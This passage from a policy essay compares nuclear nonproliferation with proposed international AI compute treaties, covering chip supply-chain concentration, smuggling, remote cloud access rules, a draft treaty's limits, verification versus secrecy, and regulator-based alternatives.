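Tracking new chips relies on the small number of companies that can make them. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, which must be exceptionally fast. A government can keep a technology from others much more easily when it needs the help of three companies instead of the 6 to 59 that make each controlled nuclear item.

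Centrifuges might have been hard to control even if they had few suppliers. R. Scott Kemp argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many states, including developing ones, could build simple centrifuges without foreign help. The basic design dates from the mid-20th century, and even machines that are poor by modern standards can enrich uranium for a bomb if a state builds enough of them. Export controls could slow such a state but not stop it, so Kemp thought governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons. Iran's record at least partly supports his argument. Iran started with a foreign design and foreign parts, then built thousands of centrifuges under sanctions.

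If Kemp is right, chips are easier to withhold than centrifuges. Pakistan and North Korea both built centrifuge plants, but neither can make an advanced AI chip. A chip factory is also much harder to hide than a centrifuge workshop. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no one can now make frontier AI chips in secret, because the factories are too large and complex, and they expect this to last for some years. As limits fall and weaker chips are enough to violate them, a secret factory would become more feasible. They still expect it to be easier to find than the clusters inspectors would have to look for by then.

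In their AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn describe the concentration of chipmaking as temporary. China is the strongest case for their view. A Chinese manufacturer makes Huawei's AI chips with older lithography machines, so ASML's monopoly on the newest machines hasn't prevented production. In June 2025, US Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That September, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026.

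Those numbers are small compared with the 20.2 million chips in the world, and actual output may fall short of a production plan. But for a treaty, it matters whether a country has enough chips for a dangerous training run. If Huawei did make 600,000 chips, each half as fast as an H100, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days at 40 percent utilisation. Foreign control of the supply chain may keep most countries from building a large cluster, but it will not stop China. A chip register would therefore also need inspectors in Chinese factories.

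Even then, the register would not cover all the hardware that can train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards in ordinary computers, which are far too numerous for inspectors to track one by one. Most of the machines that trained Pluralis-8B used such cards. That run used only about a fortieth of the draft treaty's compute limit, and its machines needed constant coordination as owners joined 669 times and left 607 times. It is still the clearest evidence so far of this gap in coverage.

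Smuggling reduces the benefit of having few factories, because chips can be diverted after they leave. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in a single cluster, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China.

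Centrifuge parts have also been smuggled, most famously by A. Q. Khan's network. The chips in these cases went missing under export controls, which mostly check the buyer at the time of sale. A treaty with a register of serial numbers and repeated inspections would do better, because an owner who had sold a chip illegally could not show it to an inspector, so inspectors would at least know how many were missing.

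### Using machines in another country

A country without centrifuges can pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium. The uranium crosses a border as feed and comes back as enriched product, in steel cylinders that inspectors can weigh and sample. A year's fuel for one large reactor contains about 27 tonnes of uranium, or some 40 tonnes as gas. The foreign operator controls the enrichment level and can refuse to go above 5 percent.

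A country without enough chips can rent them abroad, so that only data crosses the border. The 26 trillion tokens in the earlier training example amount to roughly 100 terabytes of text, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in about a day. The trained weights, at 400 gigabytes, would come back over the same line in just over five minutes. Because the chips never move, neither border controls nor a register of chip locations would reveal the rental.

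Governments noticed this problem in export controls before they had to deal with it in any treaty. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts sales of advanced chips to China. In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) said that companies also needed a licence to send such chips to Chinese-owned firms in other countries. The guidance did not cover data centres under other ownership that rented their chips to Chinese customers.

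According to BIS (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers chips whose owner later switches them to such customers.

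The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This unit multiplies speed (here in trillions of operations per second) by the number of bits in each number, as the draft treaty's measure of cluster size does. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, that many chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days but would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The threshold would therefore keep a customer from training one of today's largest models at a single site, but it is too high to enforce the draft treaty.

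The rule adds together the chips in "linked" data centres, which share resources and work as a unified whole, so BIS has considered scattered clusters. But its definition fits one operator with several connected sites better than a customer who rents from unrelated companies and connects the chips through software, as the volunteers did for Covenant-72B. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the counting works.

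The United States can enforce such a rule abroad only because data centres want American chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The threat would be weaker if they could buy equally good chips elsewhere, so control over remote use depends on the same concentrated supply chain as control over ownership. BIS now also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. CyberScoop reports that the Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal".

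Remote use helps enforcement because the owner of rented chips can cut off a customer overnight, and can check who the customer is and how many chip-hours they use. In this respect, a rented chip resembles a centrifuge in a foreign plant, which its owner can switch off. But the operator of a foreign enrichment plant knows exactly what it has produced, while a cloud company may not know what its customer has trained. The customer can also keep the finished weights after losing access to the chips. The November rule removed the export-control category for model weights, which the US government had created in January 2025 and four months later decided not to enforce.

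A treaty between the United States and China would have to cover data centres in countries that had not joined. Even if inspectors counted every chip in both countries correctly, a company based in either one could train a forbidden model in a third country. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the agreement.

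## Which limits of the Iran deal could be carried over to AI?

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the fullest attempt to write compute limits into a treaty. Its fifteen articles are meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. After each article, the drafters explain their choices and list precedents, mostly from arms control. They point out that a precedent shows only that states can agree to something, not that it will work, and they call their numbers guesses.

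The Iran deal restrained one country in return for sanctions relief. The draft would restrain the United States and China first, and then everyone else. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often mix up. IAEA safeguards check that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In arms control, each state checks that the other is keeping to their agreement. The draft borrows from both. Even where a limit from the Iran deal would suit AI technically, the United States and China would each have to accept it from a rival.

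| Limit in the Iran deal | Counterpart in the draft | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | No cap on chips at monitored sites, at most 16 H100-equivalents per cluster elsewhere | Needs changing, from how many machines there are to where they are |
| Enrichment to 3.67 percent | No training run above 10^24 FLOP, approval needed above 10^22 | Needs changing, because the limit has to fall over time |
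| 300 kg stockpile | No limit on weights, but a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models | No workable counterpart |
| Research on newer centrifuges | Restrictions on research into chips and training methods | Survives for chips, very hard to enforce for training methods |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | Tracking of every new AI chip from the factory | Survives |

### The number of machines

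The Iran deal capped centrifuges to keep Iran about a year away from one bomb's worth of uranium. The same approach would leave a country with very few chips. At 40 percent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. A treaty would have to limit a country to about 7,900 H100s to keep it a year away from a training run of 10^26 FLOP. By the earlier estimate, giving 100 million people 20 chatbot answers a day each would take 23,000 H100s.

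Because AI chips also have ordinary civilian uses, the draft lets countries keep as many as they like, provided that any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s is at a declared site open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register with locations and serial numbers. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could use their chips remotely after the move.

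The 16-chip limit also covers memory, so a cluster needs monitoring if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This is often the stricter test for newer chips. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an owner could keep only nine unmonitored. On the earlier benchmark, nine H200s would run about 12 agents, compared with 22 for the 16 H200s that a speed limit alone would allow.

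The drafters included memory to make it harder to split a training run among many small sites. They also count separate machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the owners connect them to work on the same job. The volunteers who trained Covenant-72B used connections about fifty times slower than that. If similar volunteers used slightly smaller machines, only the rule about working on the same job would cover them, and inspectors would first have to find out that they were working together.

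Scher and colleagues admit that leaving so many chips in place shortens breakout time. If governments destroyed the chips and shut the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Under the draft, it could start a forbidden run the day it decided to break the treaty, and the largest known data centre could pass 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. The drafters accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. As a safeguard, operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

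### The enrichment ceiling

The draft's closest equivalent to the 3.67 percent ceiling is its ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would submit all the code and data and an estimate of the compute, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The code could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

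The approved list is meant to keep the compute limit from becoming outdated. A developer who discovered a better training method could not legally use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body added it to the list.

The drafters cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent. Under that treaty, the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, which shows that states sometimes accept limits below what they already have, as they would under the draft. The drafters also cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. This precedent is weaker because a 150-kiloton explosion is equally powerful whoever sets it off, while the ability of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP depends on who trained it and when.

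A treaty could instead limit the abilities a model shows in tests, which would be closer to sampling uranium. The draft uses tests to decide when the compute limits need lowering. Tests would come too late as the main limit, because the model would already exist and someone might have copied it. A test result can also change while the weights stay the same. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting an old model might make it much better at a critical task.

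The drawback is that the world would go without useful abilities that larger models might have had. To reduce this loss, the draft lets the technical body exempt fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would then have to check that a large "medical" model was not also a general-purpose one.

### The stockpile

The draft does not limit which model weights a country may hold. It estimates that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and it expects many of these to be available for download. Since nobody can recall a published model, the draft lets people keep using existing ones and bans only further training beyond 10^23 FLOP. This is like letting a country keep its whole uranium stockpile but enrich it only slightly further.

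The drafters could be this permissive because they judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. If a model could, they write, a treaty would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive monitoring. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematics differs from AI research, but it would be hard to make the same judgement confidently today.

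A limit on chips could serve one function of Iran's stockpile limit. A country that sends model weights abroad still has the originals, but one that ships out its chips has fewer left, as Iran had less uranium after shipping it out. The draft treaty's withdrawal clause relies on this. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, permanently disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or transfer them to a place the treaty's council approved.

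Scher and colleagues say that this goes further than the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. A government determined to leave also seems unlikely to spend its last year giving up its chips. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. The drafters mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. These would work on an unwilling government, but each side would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

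### Research on better machines

The Iran deal let Iran test only four newer types of centrifuge with uranium. The draft would restrict research on more efficient training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on better chips and ways of making them. The aim is to slow the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

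Chip research fits the Iran model fairly well, because a new design has no effect until a factory makes it. Training methods are much harder to control, because testing a new one may take only one chip, whereas testing a new centrifuge requires a centrifuge and uranium. Gundlach and colleagues measured the value of well-known inventions in runs of up to about 10^18 FLOP, which an H100 can complete in about 40 minutes.

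The draft would therefore have the United States and China monitor researchers by interviewing them, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. The drafters concede that a small group working on a different approach with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

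One precedent for restricting AI research by treaty is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, including a private company, produces it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Another is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Both come from a field that governments kept secret almost from the start, whereas much of what AI researchers know is already published. A treaty could therefore slow further discoveries but could not make the published ones secret.

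### Making and buying machines

The Iran deal's surveillance of centrifuge parts carries over best. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factories that make its processor and memory to the declared site where an operator installs it. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which let inspectors watch the gates of a former missile factory for up to thirteen years. They could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

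Scher and colleagues note that inspectors cannot tell what a chip can do by looking at it as easily as they can recognise a missile. They suggest identifying AI chips by their large, fast memory and specialised circuits, and leave the definition to an annex. The definition would need regular updates as designs changed.

Much of this monitoring would take place in Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. The drafters propose a similar arrangement for chip factories.

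The Iran deal also covered purchases. Iran needed approval for a wide range of nuclear-related imports through a UN channel, and Baker calls this channel the deal's one new monitoring mechanism. The draft treaty would require 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips. Normally, members would get approval and non-members would be refused. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China, even when the buyer was a member, because a factory could keep supplying a country for years after that country left the treaty.

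The council could also limit the number of chips made each year to what was needed for replacements and modest growth. This limit resembles the Iran deal's one-for-one replacement of broken centrifuges, and it is the draft's only direct way to control the world's total number of chips. The limit would be expensive, and the draft acknowledges that the treaty would hurt industry and financial markets and that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

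### Inspections either side could block

The Iran deal gave Iran up to 24 days to let IAEA inspectors into a suspected undeclared site, while the draft would give a country 24 hours. The draft would let governments request these "challenge inspections" anywhere, up to 20 times a year in each country.

But the council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Iran had no such veto under its deal, because five of the eight members of the joint commission could decide what access the inspectors needed. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this problem, although their draft lets each country use its own satellites and spies and offers asylum to whistleblowers.

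As a last resort, the draft would allow "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. Precedents include Stuxnet, the software that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. The 2025 attacks are a discouraging precedent for a treaty that depends on verification, because Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since then.

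### What eight proposals share, and what they neglect

The draft is one of eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. The proposals mostly agree on methods. Seven would put inspectors in data centres, seven would keep a register of where chips are, and six would track chips from the factory. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would move chips into monitored sites.

The eight proposals agree much less on numbers. Four leave the limits open, and the other four would ban training runs above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. That thousandfold gap equals three years of progress if training methods improve tenfold a year, or a little over six years if they improve threefold. Three proposals would regulate clusters by size, starting at about 16, 100 and 1,000 H100s.

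Koopmanschap and Barten find that the eight proposals mostly cover chips already under inspection, with less on keeping new chips from escaping control and on finding hidden ones. Two have no measures for finding hidden chips, and only two would cap chip production. None examines whether its methods would still work as dangerous models came to need less compute.

Nuclear inspection began with the same imbalance. According to Baker, negotiators designed the IAEA's main safeguards system around declared facilities, partly because they assumed that intelligence agencies would find any others. Iraq then came close to building a bomb in a secret programme that used buildings next to inspected ones, and the world learned of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, but each state had to ratify it separately. If an AI treaty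 postponed the search for hidden chips, its members might discover a secret programme too late to respond.

The survey assumes that each country enforces the rules at home. It leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after someone detects a violation.

### Can inspectors check compliance without learning secrets?

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a warning from the failed 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections were useful because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also be used to spy. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

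Daley considers a milder agreement than the draft, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, but would not cap the runs. Daley argues that even under this agreement, access that proves compliance also exposes secrets, and restricting access to protect them leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand still more access. Better AI tools let inspectors detect more violations, but also let them infer more about everything else in the same records.

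Inspectors could keep recordings from sensors, such as power sensors, and analyse them again years later with better tools, so an operator could not know how much information it was revealing.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would expose far more. Foreign inspectors would see all the code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. The draft requires supervised access and forbids inspectors from removing data, but they could still remember what they had read. The approved list would limit the damage somewhat, because the code could contain only methods that both governments already knew, but the data would still be valuable. Scher and colleagues count leaks among the treaty's risks, and they would allow less intrusive inspections at military and intelligence sites, which are also the places a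 rival would most want to see.

Baker is more hopeful because nuclear inspectors overcame similar difficulties. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the inspected country opened the front of a missile but kept a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Countries also accepted cameras near secret centrifuges. Baker cites a 1998 IAEA history that found no substantiated case of the agency leaking confidential safeguards information.

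The soft cover worked because inspectors needed only to count the warheads. An equivalent for AI would be a device that reported how much computation a chip had done but not what it was for. Baker's optimism depends on someone developing such a device, and on-chip metering still needs research. Until it is ready, Daley's warning applies fully to a treaty that relies on inspectors reading code and data.

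Baker also recommends starting with a limited system and extending it. The IAEA first inspected only research reactors, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Daley's agreement on advance declarations would be a natural first step. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a similar agreement under which the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs before any limits take effect.

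A better verification device would not help if one side expected to win. Daley notes that some Cold War treaties rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A country that thinks a lead in AI could become permanent has little reason to give its rival any warning. Panda notes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political.

### What the critics would build instead

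Horowitz and Kahn, in their AI Frontiers essay, argue that work on a nuclear-style agency takes time away from more practical solutions. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that nobody else can do without. They think AI has no such input, so they expect export controls to delay the technology's spread but not stop it. They add that if freely available models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to stockpile restricted chips, and a cartel will have less to control.

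They would instead extend the work of bodies that already set rules for widely available technologies. Their examples are the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Existing regulators would write rules for AI in their own fields, from bank loans to weapons testing.

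Afina and Lewis (2023) describe the alternative in more detail in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, published by the British policy institute Chatham House. A regulator like the FDA would let companies release AI products in stages, with audits and risk assessments. An international panel like the one on climate change would gather evidence for governments. The ITU, which revises its radio regulations at regular conferences, could be a model for rules that change with the technology.

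This would be much easier to start than the draft treaty, because most countries already have regulators and none would have to open its data centres to a rival. The rules would also cover harms that a compute limit does not address, such as those Afina and Lewis say fall on ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Regulators would judge the finished product, so the rules would apply however little compute went into it.

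Product regulators have less influence over a model that nobody is selling. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, a regulator of public releases would have had nothing to approve, even though the model existed and someone could have stolen it. The FDA controls human trials of new drugs before companies can sell them, so an AI regulator could also step in before release. But it would have no power over a foreign government's secret project. International aviation standards work largely because airlines that ignore them may lose access to foreign airports. A government that secretly trained a forbidden model would face no such penalty unless someone found out.

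Updating the limits fast enough is another difficulty. The ITU's radio conferences take place every three to four years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 27 to 81 between conferences. The draft treaty also provides for a review conference only every three years, but its technical body could change the limits in between.

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, and Horowitz and Kahn consider superintelligence unproven. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a halt that might last decades. Someone who puts the chance close to zero has no reason to accept the draft's restrictions. Product standards would not be enough for those who agree with the drafters, because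 such standards provide no way to stop a model before anyone trains it.

Governments could also do both, with a national regulator deciding which models the public may use and a treaty limiting what anyone may train. Horowitz and Kahn's point about wasted effort would still apply to the diplomats and money. But different people would do most of the technical work. A drug regulator assessing a diagnostic model needs doctors and statisticians, while a chip register needs engineers and customs officers.
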